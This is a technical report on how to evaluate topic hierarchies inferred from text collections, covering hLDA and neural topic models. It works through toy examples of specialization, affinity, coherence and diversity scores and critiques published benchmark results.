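# Measuring the quality of inferred topic hierarchies

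## What is a topic hierarchy, and what would make one good?

A topic hierarchy is a tree of subjects that an algorithm infers from a collection of texts, with general topics near the top and more specific ones below. In a newspaper archive, for example, the algorithm might place topics about football and baseball under a topic about sport. Nobody has to label the articles first, because the algorithm uses only which words occur in which documents. Researchers have used these trees to browse large collections, retrieve documents and summarize text.

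In this report, a "topic" is a probability distribution over words. Every word in the vocabulary gets a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A topic about sport gives high probability to "game" and "team" and almost none to "senate". Because vocabularies contain thousands of words, people look only at a topic's top words, usually the five or ten with the highest probability, and supply a name such as "sport" themselves. A word can be a top word in more than one topic, as "bank" may be in a topic about finance and another about rivers.

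A topic hierarchy is a tree with one topic at each node. The topmost node is the root, and nodes with nothing below them are leaves. An edge joins a parent to a child one level down, and children of the same parent are siblings. Some methods let a child have several parents. The structure is then a graph but not strictly a tree, and the questions about its quality stay the same.

### Where the tree comes from

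*Hierarchical Topic Models and the Nested Chinese Restaurant Process* (Blei, Griffiths and colleagues, 2003) introduced hierarchical latent Dirichlet allocation (hLDA), which is still one of the standard methods. hLDA assumes, as a simplification, that each document is generated from a path through the tree from the root to a leaf, with each word drawn from one of the topics on that path. Given a set of documents, the algorithm searches for a tree, a set of topics and an assignment of documents to paths that together make those documents probable.

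hLDA also determines how many branches each node gets, using a rule that favors branches already in use. If m − 1 documents have passed through a node, the next document follows a branch that mᵢ documents have taken with probability mᵢ/(γ + m − 1) and opens a new one with probability γ/(γ + m − 1), where the user sets γ. For example, with γ = 1 and nine earlier documents, six on one branch and three on another, the tenth document follows the first branch with probability 0.6, follows the second with probability 0.3, and opens a new one with probability 0.1. The algorithm then adjusts these probabilities based on the document's words.

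Branching is therefore built into these models, and they produce a tree from almost any input. Koltcov et al. (2021), in *Analysis and tuning of hierarchical topic models based on Renyi entropy approach*, ran hLDA with the depth fixed at three levels on 8,630 Russian news articles that people had sorted into ten classes with no nesting. With one setting for how concentrated the topics should be, ten runs gave between 6 and 11 topics on the second level and between 31 and 67 on the third. The tree was not necessarily wrong, since news with flat labels can still have subtopics. But the existence of a third level is not evidence of subtopics, because the user chose the number of levels.

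In *The Nested Chinese Restaurant Process and Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Topic Hierarchies*, Blei, Griffiths and Jordan (2007) acknowledge that the size and shape of the tree depend on settings the user chooses. They suggest that an analyst who wants to explore a collection might try several settings until one yields a tree that suits the purpose. This is a sensible way to browse but a poor way to find out whether the topics are really nested.

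### Why there is rarely a correct tree to compare with

Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* that an inferred tree is hard to check against the right one, because anyone who had the right tree would not need to generate one. A researcher also cannot find the right tree by trying every option, since even a toy example with 16 concepts has about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible trees.

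One way to get a known answer is to make up the data. Blei and colleagues generated 50 collections of artificial documents from each of five known three-level trees, then ran hLDA on them. The algorithm recovered exactly the right tree for 30% to 70% of the collections, depending on the tree, and was usually off by no more than one leaf. This was the easy case because the documents, unlike newspaper articles, came from the kind of process that hLDA assumes.

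Another substitute is a collection that people have already sorted into nested categories. Koltcov et al. say that very few of these exist, and a website's product categories are only one of many reasonable ways to divide its products.

For a long time, researchers judged topic hierarchies by reading them. *Latent Tree Models for Hierarchical Topic Detection* (2016) states that no metric for the quality of topic hierarchies was known, so it compares them manually. In one group of business topics, its method separated the economy, the stock market and companies, while a rival method mixed them up. Such a reading can be correct, but the people doing it were judging their own method. Five years later, Koltcov et al. still found no generally accepted measure of the relation between parent and child topics. Part of the difficulty is that any such measure has to assume what "above" and "below"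 mean in a tree of topics, and researchers understand these terms in at least two ways.

### Two ideas of hierarchy

For Blei and colleagues, a higher topic is one that is used more broadly. Every document's path includes the root, so the root fits the data best when it holds words that are useful in all documents, which in English are function words. The documents split up at the next level, where each topic gives high probability to words common in the documents assigned to it, and the same happens at each level below. When they ran hLDA on 1,717 abstracts from NIPS, a conference on machine learning and neuroscience, the root's top words were "the, of, a, to, and, in, is, for". One topic below it began with "neurons, visual, cells, cortex" and another with "algorithm, learning, training, method". The topics below those covered narrower subjects, including speech recognition and reinforcement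 learning.

hLDA does not require a child topic to resemble its parent. The root may put all its probability on function words while its descendants put none on them. In the 2007 paper, Blei and colleagues contrast this with hierarchical clustering, which merges similar documents step by step, so that each higher node summarizes the nodes below it and shares its most probable words with them. In hLDA, they write, "the internal nodes are not summaries of their children". They also decline to define "abstraction" formally, treating a topic as general only to the extent that many documents share it.

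The other idea is that a parent topic is a subject and its children are parts of that subject. Wang, Danilevsky and colleagues (2013), in *A Phrase Mining Framework for Recursive Construction of a Topical Hierarchy*, build trees of phrases from short texts, such as the titles of computer science papers, and want each child topic to be a subset of its parent. In their example, a topic about databases contains "query processing", "database systems" and "concurrency control", and its child contains "query processing" and "query optimization". The frequency of a phrase in a parent topic equals the sum of its frequencies in the children, so a phrase that is frequent in a child has to be at least as frequent in the parent. If "query processing" occurs 212 times in databases, 27 times in data mining and 12 times in information retrieval, it counts 251 times in the computer science topic above them.

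A topic can be part of a subject without being a kind of it. Query processing, for example, is part of the study of databases but is not a type of database. Wang and colleagues distinguish their trees from "is-a" hierarchies, in which each child is a kind of its parent. Wullschleger and colleagues work on is-a hierarchies, where an edge from beverage to bread is a mistake because bread is not a kind of beverage. A test for that mistake would reject many good edges in a tree of research fields.

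So a tree that orders topics by breadth of use needs different tests from one that divides subjects into parts. For the first, one can ask how well the model predicts unseen documents, or use topic specialization to measure whether topics at lower levels move further from the collection's overall word use. Prediction is a weak guide to what readers want, though. Koltcov et al. cite earlier evidence that models with better likelihood can have topics that are harder to interpret. For the second, one should ask whether parent and child share a vocabulary, whether the children together make up the parent, and whether a reader would group them together.

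Applying the wrong test gives misleading results. *HyHTM* (2023) measures how well the words of parent and child topics go together, and reports very low values for hLDA in most cases. Because of how hLDA fills its upper levels, it would probably score low even when it worked exactly as Blei and colleagues intended. The low values still count against hLDA for anyone who wants a tree of subjects.

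### A small tree and two measures

A made-up collection with a six-word vocabulary is enough to show how the scores work. In its topic hierarchy, Sport has two children, Football and Baseball, and Politics is at the same level as Sport.

| | game | team | goal | pitcher | vote | law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sport | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
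| Football | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseball | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Politics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Cosine similarity compares two rows of such a table. It multiplies the rows word by word, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Probabilities are never negative, so the result runs from 0, for topics with no word in common, to 1, for identical topics. For Sport and Football, the products add up to 0.2625 and the lengths are 0.561 and 0.612, so the similarity is 0.76. For Sport and Politics, it is 0. An hLDA-style root that held only "the" and "of" would also score 0 against every topic in the table, including its own descendants.

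Cosine similarity uses nothing but the probabilities inside the topics. If one topic says "soccer" where the other says "football", the match earns no credit. Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) goes back to the documents instead, and measures how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts:

NPMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ] / ( −log p(x, y) )

Here p(x) is the share of documents that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. The score is −1 for words that never occur together, 0 for words that occur together as often as expected by chance, and 1 for words that only ever occur together. Suppose that of 1,000 documents, 200 contain "game", 50 contain "pitcher" and 40 contain both. By chance, both words would appear in 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 of the documents, or 10 of them. The actual share is 0.04, four times as much. Using natural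 logarithms, the NPMI is log 4 / (−log 0.04) = 1.386 / 3.219, or about 0.43.

Researchers score a topic's coherence by averaging NPMI over pairs of its top words. For parent–child coherence, they take one word of each pair from the parent and the other from the child. NPMI is unreliable for rare words. If two words each appear in only one document out of 1,000, and it is the same document, the pair gets the maximum score of 1, even if the overlap is a coincidence.

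### Six properties of a good tree

A topic tree can meet or fail at least six criteria. Its topics should be interpretable and become more specific with depth. Children should be related to their parents, and siblings should differ from one another. Each edge should run from a broader topic to a narrower one, and a parent's children should together cover its subject.

Interpretability gets the most attention in the literature, and a flat list of topics needs it just as much as a tree does. Every topic in a tree can be interpretable even if the edges between topics are wrong. In *Exploiting Contextual Embeddings in Hierarchical Topic Modeling*, Viegas, Pereira and colleagues (2024) reached NPMI values of 0.93 or higher, close to the maximum, on all twelve of their datasets. But they also found near-duplicate topics and the same words repeated across the tree. NPMI scored each topic separately,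 so this repetition did not lower the scores.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Affinity, Rationality, and Diversity of Hierarchical Topic Modeling*, give examples of bad edges from HyperMiner, an earlier neural topic model. A parent topic about the army had children with the words "game", "music" and "school", which have no evident connection to it. Elsewhere in the output, a parent and its children all covered image segmentation at the same level of detail, so readers learned nothing more specific by going down a level. Two of those children also repeated each other.

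Improving one of these properties can worsen another. Copying a parent's words into its child makes the two as similar as possible, but the child is no more specific than the parent. Picking children at random from unrelated subjects makes siblings very distinct. A worthless tree can therefore easily do well on any single score. Recent work such as *CobwebTM* (2026) reports topic coherence, parent–child coherence and sibling diversity separately.

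Direction is easier to overlook. Cosine similarity and NPMI are symmetric, so they give the same value whichever topic is the parent. In the toy tree, the edge between Sport and Football would still score 0.76 if Football were the parent. We need other evidence that Sport is the broader topic. Criteria for handmade taxonomies don't help much either. Wullschleger and colleagues note that these criteria leave out the check that a child is a subtype of its parent, presumably because people rarely get this wrong. We can't assume the same of algorithms.

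The toy tree does badly on coverage. Football and Baseball each give "game" a probability of 0.25, so no mixture of the two can reach Sport's 0.40. Together they can account for at most half of Sport's probability, 0.3 from Football and 0.2 from Baseball, because those amounts use up all of Sport's probability for "goal" and "pitcher". The other half is entirely "game" and "team". A third child may be missing, or reports on every sport may use those words. The gap is a defect under the additive rule of Wang and colleagues, but a good tree should have it according to Blei and colleagues, because shared words belong at the parent.

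### The same question for features of neural networks

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, have begun to build trees of features instead of topics. The features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a feature, with a direction in activation space, called its decoder vector, and an activation strength on each input, which is zero for most inputs. People interpret a feature by reading the inputs on which it is active, much as they interpret a topic by its top words, and some features look broader than others. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, gives the example of fruit as a parent with apple, banana and pear as its children. One might call fruit the parent of apple if the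 apple feature is active only where the fruit feature is active too, and *Tree SAE* (2026) describes earlier work as relying on just this condition. Standard SAE training imposes no hierarchy, so the edges are a claim that someone adds afterward. Several newer designs, which *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) lists, build the tree into the dictionary itself, so they may produce a tree whether or not the features are really hierarchical. Scores designed for topics can't be applied to features unchanged, because a decoder vector is not a probability distribution and can have negative entries, and a feature has no top words until somebody compiles them from the inputs that activate it.

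## Do topics become more specific with depth?

Topic specialization can show that Sport is a broader topic than Football, which symmetric scores cannot, because it gives each topic a number of its own. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling topic hierarchies with the recursive Chinese restaurant process*, proposed it along with a second score for how closely parents resemble their children. It compares each topic with the word distribution of the whole collection:

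TS(k) = 1 − cos(φₖ, φ_norm)

Here φₖ is the word distribution of topic k, and φ_norm is the word distribution of the whole collection, which stands in for the most general topic. The score is 0 for a topic with the same word distribution as the collection and 1 for a topic that shares no words with it. For Football in the toy tree, the products add up to 0.1875 and the lengths are 0.612 and 0.430, so the similarity is 0.71 and the specialization is 0.29. To judge a tree, researchers average the scores of the topics on each level and check whether the average rises from the root to the leaves.

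Kim and colleagues used the score to compare the nested Chinese restaurant process (nCRP), hLDA's branching rule, with their own recursive version (rCRP). In rCRP, a document can draw on any topic in the tree instead of only those along a single path. They applied rCRP to *New York Times* articles, Wikipedia articles and film ratings. It predicted unseen data better than nCRP did, and its topics became more specialized toward the leaves.

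Later papers calculate the score slightly differently. *Tree-Structured Topic Modeling with Nonparametric Neural Variational Inference* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2021) builds φ_norm by counting every occurrence of a word. *An internet reviews topic hierarchy mining method based on modified continuous renormalization* (Qi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) counts the documents that contain the word, so a word repeated fifty times in one review counts once, and adds a small constant. *Tree-Structured Neural Topic Model* (Isonuma, Mori and colleagues, 2020) reports the cosine similarity itself, without the subtraction, so a low score there means a specific topic.

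### Scores by level

Isonuma and colleagues introduced a neural model called TSNTM and compared it with an nCRP model on newsgroup posts and on Amazon reviews of laptop bags. The nCRP model's root topic was more general than TSNTM's, but otherwise topic specificity changed with depth in roughly the same way in both models.

TSNTM's design encourages topics to become more specific with depth. The model gives each word a raw score, divides it by a number called the temperature, and turns the results into probabilities. The temperature falls from 10 at the root to about 3.2 on the second level and 2.2 on the third. If one word's raw score is 5 points higher than another's, the first word is 1.6 times as probable at the root, 4.9 times on the second level and 10 times on the third. Other things being equal, deeper topics therefore concentrate on fewer words, whatever the documents contain.

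Chen and colleagues found that TSNTM's second-level topics were more specialized than its third-level ones. Specialization scores rose with depth, as they should, for rCRP and their own model. hLDA's scores rose sharply between the second and third levels, especially on the newsgroup posts. They attribute this jump to hLDA's single path per document, which ties every third-level topic to one topic above it.

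*HyHTM* gives the scores of three models on eight collections. The third model, hARTM, learns a flat set of topics for each level and then links the levels. Each cell gives the averages for levels 1, 2 and 3, rounded to two decimals.

| Collection | hLDA | TSNTM | hARTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoVAST | 0.22, 0.83, 0.81 | 0.08, 0.19, 0.28 | 0.15, 0.59, 0.72 |
| Neurips | 0.07, 0.07, 0.74 | 0.91, 0.17, 0.12 | 0.23, 0.32, 0.67 |
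| BBC | 0.19, 0.55, 0.75 | 0.26, 0.32, 0.30 | 0.36, 0.58, 0.73 |
| 20News | 0.31, 0.49, 0.52 | 0.31, 0.49, 0.52 | 0.49, 0.83, 0.95 |
| Enron | 0.08, 0.39, 0.86 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.38 | 0.40, 0.72, 0.85 |
| Amazon | 0.07, 0.15, 0.94 | 0.20, 0.38, 0.38 | 0.53, 0.88, 0.96 |
| Web of Science | 0.09, 0.50, 0.78 | 0.19, 0.37, 0.31 | 0.42, 0.81, 0.96 |
| AGNews | 0.15, 0.33, 0.92 | 0.22, 0.50, 0.67 | 0.52, 0.87, 0.95 |

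Two entries look like mistakes. hLDA and TSNTM have identical scores on 20News, a collection of newsgroup posts, and the hLDA scores are probably the wrong ones. They have two decimals in the original, where every other hLDA figure has three, and Chen and colleagues saw hLDA's largest jump on this collection. The other suspect entry is TSNTM's 0.91 on Neurips, which would mean the root has almost nothing in common with the collection it should summarize.

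Leaving those aside, hARTM's average rises at every step on all eight collections, and hLDA's nearly always does. TSNTM's often stalls or falls at the third level. hARTM has the best trees by this score, but *HyHTM* found that the space branch of its 20News tree also held documents about medicine and baseball. hLDA's scores rise even though its parent–child coherence is usually low.

The columns are hard to compare with each other, too. hLDA and TSNTM have a single root, while hARTM has ten topics on its first level, a hundred on its second and a thousand on its third. Each of ten topics that divide a collection will differ from the average more than a single root does, so hARTM starts higher. On Neurips, hLDA put only one topic on the second level. That topic scored 0.071, close to the root's 0.069, which is expected because it had no sibling topics to differ from.

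### Specific or just rare?

In the toy tree, Sport scores 0.16 for specialization, Football 0.29, Baseball 0.38 and Politics 0.48. Both of Sport's children score higher than Sport, as they should. But Politics scores higher than either of them, even though it is a level above them and is not a narrower subject. It scores high because "vote" and "law" make up only 30% of the words in the collection, while the four sports words make up 70%.

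Suppose the collection had the opposite mix, with 70% political words and 30% sports words, and the proportions within each group stayed the same. The score for Politics would fall from 0.48 to 0.05 and the score for Sport would rise from 0.16 to 0.72, even though neither topic had changed. The score measures how far a topic is from the average document, so it can be high because the topic is narrow or because its subject is rare in the collection.

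Specialization also rises when a topic concentrates its probability on fewer words. A topic that consists entirely of "game", the most common word in the collection, scores 0.42, more than Football or Baseball. A topic split evenly between two garbled strings, each making up 0.1% of the collection, scores 0.997. A model that collects typing errors and stray formatting codes in its leaves will therefore raise its average specialization at the lowest level.

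### A random tree also passes

Average specificity scores can rise with depth even in a tree whose topics don't represent any subjects. Suppose a collection of 10,000 words of running text contains 500 different words, each occurring 20 times. The words are split at random into ten groups of 1,000, each of those is split at random into ten groups of 100, and the word frequencies in each group are treated as a topic. The root is the whole collection, so it scores 0. The second-level topics score about 0.17 on average, and the third-level topics about 0.59. A group of 100 words has to leave out at least 400 of the 500 different words, so its word frequencies can't closely match those of the collection.

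Real topic models smooth their estimates, which weakens this effect, but their deep topics are often estimated from very little text. Eshima and Mochihashi (2023), in *Scale-Invariant Infinite Hierarchical Topic Model*, explain that the usual ways of growing a tree make each topic's expected share shrink exponentially with depth. In one setting they plot, it falls by a factor of about 2.6 per level. An nCRP model they ran on BBC news articles produced 517 topics, or one for every three or four training documents. In *HyHTM*, hLDA produced only 35 topics on BBC news. The two runs used different software and settings, and their averages by level would not be comparable.

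Papers that use the score usually compare models with one another. A better comparison would be with a random tree that has the same number of topics per level and the same amount of text per topic, because an increase in specificity with depth is evidence of structure only if it exceeds the increase in the random tree.

A rise in specialization with depth is even less informative when the tree is built by a criterion close to the score. Qi and colleagues report that average specialization increased from root to leaf on all nine of their book review collections, and conclude that their hierarchy is reasonable. Their method groups keywords into boxes and puts the boxes linked to many others on the upper levels. Keywords with many links tend to be frequent, so the method itself made those levels likely to resemble the collection as a whole.

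### Other ways to measure specificity

An alternative is the entropy of a topic's word distribution, −Σ p(w) log p(w), which is high when the topic spreads its probability over many words. It doesn't depend on how common the subject is. With natural logarithms, Sport has an entropy of 1.25 and Football and Baseball both have 1.04, so the difference between the siblings disappears. But Politics has the lowest entropy, 0.67, because the vocabulary contains only two political words. Conversely, a junk topic spread evenly over hundreds of rare strings would look very general.

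Other uses of entropy have little to do with the breadth of a topic's vocabulary. Qi et al. calculate the entropy of a box's links to other boxes and place boxes with high entropy higher up. Their formula counts every link equally, so the entropy is just the logarithm of the number of linked boxes. Koltcov et al. use Renyi entropy, a generalization of ordinary entropy, to choose settings such as the number of topics on each level, not to measure how specific a topic is.

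Eshima and Mochihashi plotted the probabilities of nine individual words at six depths of their tree for BBC news. Names such as "Ronaldo" and "Sony" became more probable toward the bottom, while general terms were more frequent near the top. This approach is easy to understand and closer to what readers mean by "specific". But nine selected words are an illustration rather than a test, and many subjects have no proper nouns to track.

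Exclusivity also differs from rarity, because a word can be common in the collection and still belong almost entirely to one topic. *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content with word frequency* (2012) uses words that are both frequent and exclusive to describe the topics in a tree made by professional editors. In a large randomized experiment with online workers, these lists were easier to interpret than lists of the most frequent words. This supports using exclusivity to label topics, but the experiment didn't test whether exclusive words belong lower in a tree. Deng (2025) instead builds specificity into a model of online reviews of competing brands. In that model, general words tend to recur in topics near the root and specific words in topics near the leaves.

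Counting how many documents contain a topic's top words is simpler than any of these, but it again fails to separate specific topics from rare ones. A fixed reference would avoid this problem. For example, one could look up how deep a topic's top words sit in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. But how general a word is depends on the collection. In the laptop-bag reviews of Isonuma and colleagues, the root's top words were "quality, months, zipper, time, back". "Zipper" is general in bag reviews, though it is fairly specific in English as a whole. *HyHTM* raises a similar concern that its word hierarchy, learned from Wikipedia, may not fit collections that use words differently.

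### Comparing each child with its own parent

Averages by level ignore the edges, so randomly reassigning children among parents on the same level does not change them. In the toy tree, the first level averages 0.32 and the second 0.34, a small rise in the right direction. If we move Football and Baseball from Sport to Politics, both averages stay the same because no topic has changed its level. Yet Politics, at 0.48, now has children at 0.29 and 0.38, both less specialized than their parent.

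It is therefore worth reporting the share of edges on which the child is more specialized than its parent, and by how much. Comparing each child with its parent also removes some of the influence of rarity. In the collection with 70% political words, Sport scores 0.72, Football 0.76 and Baseball 0.79, so the three topics stay in the same order even though their scores have changed. The order holds because Sport and its children use the same four words, so making those words rarer reduces each topic's similarity to the collection by the same factor.

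A correct edge can still fail this test. Suppose football dominates the archive, and the six words, in the order of the original table, have shares of 0.20, 0.20, 0.35, 0.02, 0.15 and 0.08. If the topics stay the same, Sport scores 0.24 and Football only 0.07, because the average document is now largely about football. A model fitted to this archive might also learn a different Sport topic, but a correct edge could still fail wherever one child makes up most of its parent's documents.

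A wrong edge can also easily pass the test that a child be more specialized than its parent. hLDA's topics for Amazon reviews average 0.15 on the second level and 0.94 on the third, so almost any third-level topic would be more specialized than almost any second-level one. For example, the topic made of garbled strings would pass as a child of Sport, since its specialization is 0.997 and Sport's is 0.16. Ruling out such an edge requires a measure of whether parent and child are about the same thing. Shuffling the children among the parents on the level above would show how much the test depends on the edges. If the share of passing edges hardly drops, specialization can't distinguish a good edge from a random one.

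## Is a child topic related to its parent without repeating it?

Hierarchical affinity rules out the topic of garbled strings as a child of Sport, because the two have no words in common. The score, also from Kim and colleagues, consists of two averages:

child affinity = mean of cos(φₚ, φ_c) over every parent p and each of its children c

non-child affinity = mean of cos(φₚ, φ_q) over every parent p and each topic q on the children's level that is not a child of p

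In the toy tree, Sport has a similarity of 0.76 to Football and 0.69 to Baseball, so child affinity is 0.73. Politics has no children and its similarity to Football and Baseball is 0, so non-child affinity is 0. If we move Football and Baseball from Sport to Politics, child affinity falls to 0 and non-child affinity rises to 0.73. The same move left average specialization unchanged.

Non-child affinity also serves as a random baseline. If the children of a large tree were shuffled among its parents, child affinity would drop to about the level of non-child affinity. Child affinity means little without this comparison, because words that are common in every topic make all topics similar. If half of every topic's probability went to "the", child affinity in the toy tree would rise from 0.73 to 0.93, but non-child affinity would rise from 0 to 0.69, so the gap would shrink to 0.24.

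*HyHTM* compares affinities between the second and third levels of its trees. The paper's own model, also called HyHTM, had the highest child affinity and the largest gap between child and non-child affinity on all eight collections. For hLDA and TSNTM, the two affinities were very similar, so by this measure their edges were hardly better than random ones. hARTM had high child affinity and almost no non-child affinity, despite its muddled space branch. A parent that mixes three subjects can still be very similar to a child that mixes them in the same way.

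A wide gap is also fairly easy to get. HyHTM had 100 second-level topics with ten children each, so every parent had 990 non-children, most of them presumably on other subjects. A child only has to be on a roughly related subject to score above their average. If Baseball were a child of Football, the pair would score 0.33, well above the 0 for Football and a topic about politics.

A stricter test compares a child's similarity to its parent with its similarity to the closest other parent. *Label Semantic Expansion via Label Guided Neural Topic Modeling* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for documents that people have labeled on two levels. Its score is the similarity between a document's mix of child-level topics and the average mix for its parent label, minus the document's similarity to the closest other parent label. On summaries of US congressional bills, the paper's model, LGNTM,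 scored 0.31, and TraCo, a model by Wu and colleagues, scored 0.07. LGNTM's higher score is expected because it had the labels during training and TraCo did not. Hierarchical affinity would also be harder to pass if it used the closest non-child topic instead of the average one.

Even then, it would give high scores to child topics that repeat their parent, including those that aren't exact copies. A child of Sport that divides its probability evenly between "game" and "team" scores 0.94, higher than Football, although it adds nothing to what readers learn from Sport.

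### Leaving out the shared words

Parent–child coherence usually avoids this problem by ignoring words that the two topics share. Let A be the parent's top words that are not in the child's list, and B the child's top words that are not in the parent's:

parent–child coherence = (1 / (|A| · |B|)) · Σ NPMI(x, y), summed over all x in A and y in B

*CobwebTM* leaves out words that parent and child share so that the score reflects specialization rather than redundancy. A word paired with itself always has an NPMI of 1, because p(w, w) equals p(w), so repeating the parent's words could otherwise raise the child's score.

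But the words that remain can represent the two topics poorly. With three top words per topic, Sport has "game, team, goal" and Baseball has "game, team, pitcher". Removing the shared words leaves only the pair "goal" and "pitcher". Suppose that "goal" occurs in 200 of 1,000 documents and "pitcher" in 50, but only 2 documents contain both, because football reports rarely mention pitchers. The edge has a coherence of −0.26, even though it is correct. The pair "game" and "pitcher", which has an NPMI of 0.43, is excluded because "game" is a shared word.

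Sport and Football have the same three top words, so there is nothing to average. This is rarer with longer word lists, but it happens at any length when a child copies its parent. The formula then divides zero by zero, and the result depends on the code. If the code skips these edges, a model whose child topics mostly copy their parents is scored only on the remaining edges. If the code gives them −1, copying gets the lowest possible score. Papers that report the score should state which rule they use.

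*HyHTM* uses a variant called hierarchical coherence, which keeps the shared words and doesn't normalize. For the n top words x of the parent and the n top words y of the child, it is

hierarchical coherence = (1 / n²) · Σ log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Under this formula, a repeated word adds −log p(w) to the sum. That is 1.6 for "game" and 3.0 for "pitcher", so the sum increases most when a child topic repeats its parent's rarest words.

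HyHTM had the highest hierarchical coherence on all eight collections. On Enron, for example, it scored 0.329, and the next best model, hARTM, scored 0.139. Part of this lead follows from the method. Before HyHTM looks for a topic's children, it gives extra weight to words close to the topic's own words in a word embedding, which places related words near each other. On 20News, HyHTM scored 0.287, and a version with an ordinary embedding scored 0.240. CluHTM, which represents documents the same way as that version but doesn't reweight the words, scored 0.127. Most of the gain over CluHTM therefore came from the reweighting. Hierarchical coherence can't show whether the children gained related words or just more of their parents' words.

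Embeddings can also be part of the score itself. *HARIN* (Seo, Joo and colleagues, 2025) combines coherence, diversity and the similarity of parents, children and siblings into one index. Zheng and colleagues borrow its parent–child part, which measures how close the two topics' top words are in an embedding and subtracts a penalty for repeated words. This counts "soccer" and "football" as related even if no document in the collection uses both. But because closeness and repetition are combined into a single number, a closely related pair with many repeated words can get the same score as a loosely related pair with none.

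### Measuring repetition separately

Wu and colleagues instead report repetition as a separate score, parent–child diversity, which is the share of unique words among the top words of a parent and its child. "Unique" could mean distinct, so that a shared word counts once. Sport and Baseball then have four distinct words among six entries and score 0.67, while two identical topics score 0.5. It could also mean appearing in only one of the two lists, in which case Sport and Baseball score 0.33 and identical topics score 0. Wu and colleagues probably used the second meaning, because they report 0.471 for one model, and the first meaning cannot give a score below 0.5 if they compare one parent with one child at a time.

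Diversity is highest for unrelated topics, such as Sport and Politics, so it is only meaningful alongside a measure of relatedness. Wu and colleagues ran eight models on five collections: papers from two conferences (NeurIPS and ACL), *New York Times* articles (NYT), Wikipedia articles (Wikitext-103) and newsgroup posts (20NG). Each cell gives parent–child coherence followed by parent–child diversity, rounded to two decimals.

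| Model | NeurIPS | ACL | NYT | Wikitext-103 | 20NG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nTSNTM | −0.35, 0.60 | −0.21, 0.67 | −0.45, 0.50 | −0.03, 0.82 | −0.09, 0.75 |
| HNTM | −0.21, 0.72 | −0.10, 0.87 | −0.14, 0.76 | −0.19, 0.90 | −0.33, 0.83 |
| NGHTM | 0.01, 0.91 | 0.06, 0.90 | −0.03, 0.82 | 0.05, 0.93 | −0.01, 0.83 |
| SawETM | −0.09, 0.79 | −0.10, 0.77 | −0.23, 0.64 | −0.19, 0.71 | −0.33, 0.56 |
| DCETM | −0.36, 0.61 | −0.35, 0.58 | −0.04, 0.80 | −0.52, 0.47 | −0.09, 0.74 |
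| ProGBN | −0.12, 0.75 | −0.06, 0.78 | −0.05, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.89 | −0.01, 0.78 |
| HyperMiner | −0.08, 0.77 | −0.06, 0.76 | −0.23, 0.64 | −0.21, 0.70 | −0.26, 0.60 |
| TraCo | 0.08, 0.96 | 0.08, 0.93 | −0.02, 0.95 | 0.17, 0.95 | 0.04, 0.90 |

TraCo scores best on both measures on every collection. But its coherence is close to 0 on all of them except Wikitext-103, so the top words of its parents and children occur together there little more often than chance predicts. *CobwebTM* later measured negative coherence for TraCo on all three collections it tested, including −0.04 on newsgroup posts.

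HNTM and SawETM have the same coherence scores to three decimals on each of ACL, Wikitext-103 and 20NG. This looks like a copying error, and HNTM's scores are probably the wrong ones. On 20NG, NGHTM has the same diversity as HNTM, but its coherence is −0.01 compared with HNTM's −0.33.

Excluding HNTM, the eleven cells with coherence below −0.2 are exactly the eleven with the lowest diversity. If the calculation dropped shared words, repetition would not directly affect the average for the remaining words. Models that repeat words may also produce bad ones, but that would hardly explain an average of −0.52 on Wikipedia, where even unrelated words sometimes occur in the same long article. More likely, the code gave repeated words a negative score, such as the −1 for words that never occur together. If so, much of the apparent lack of relatedness in this table is repetition, which the diversity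 score already measures.

Wu and colleagues also report parent–non-child diversity, which applies the diversity formula to a parent and the topics that are not its children. Most pairs of topics share few words, so a high score is easy to reach. TraCo scored at least 0.997 on every collection, and HyperMiner scored at least 0.949 even though its army topic had unrelated children. The score is more useful as a baseline for parent–child diversity. On NeurIPS, nTSNTM's parent topics shared more words with other topics' children (a diversity of 0.566) than with their own (0.603). The same was true on ACL, NYT and Wikitext-103.

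TraCo is designed to improve these scores. One component pulls each child toward its parent in the embedding space and away from other topics. When Wu and colleagues removed it, coherence on Wikitext-103 fell from 0.167 to −0.286. Another component changes how the model reconstructs documents from topics. It supplies each level with the top words of the adjacent levels, so repeating them in the level's own topics does little to improve the reconstruction. Without this component, parent–child diversity on NeurIPS fell from 0.958 to 0.772.

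How much repetition is acceptable depends on what a parent topic is meant to represent. Wu and colleagues attribute the copying in SawETM and HyperMiner to building each higher topic as a weighted sum of the lowest-level topics. But Wang and colleagues want a parent to be a sum of its children, so the most frequent words of a large child should usually appear in the parent too, and a diversity near 1 would be a warning sign.

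The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On the congressional bills, Zheng and colleagues found that LGNTM did better than TraCo on the embedding score with the overlap penalty (0.321 to 0.204) but worse on parent–child diversity (0.902 to 0.987). They found the same reversal on their collection of scientific abstracts.

This conflict appears in how Viegas and colleagues interpret a single measure. They average the word embeddings of each topic and calculate the distance between topics in the same family, meaning a main topic and its subtopics. They introduce the measure by saying that these distances should be small, but treat the largest distances as the best when they discuss the results. With ten words per topic on a collection of WhatsApp reviews, hLDA had a distance of 0.13 and f-CluHTM, the original version of CluHTM, had 0.32. hLDA is better by the stated rule, but one of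 its families contained the same subtopic five times. Small distances were a sign of repetition there, so neither smaller nor larger distances are better in general.

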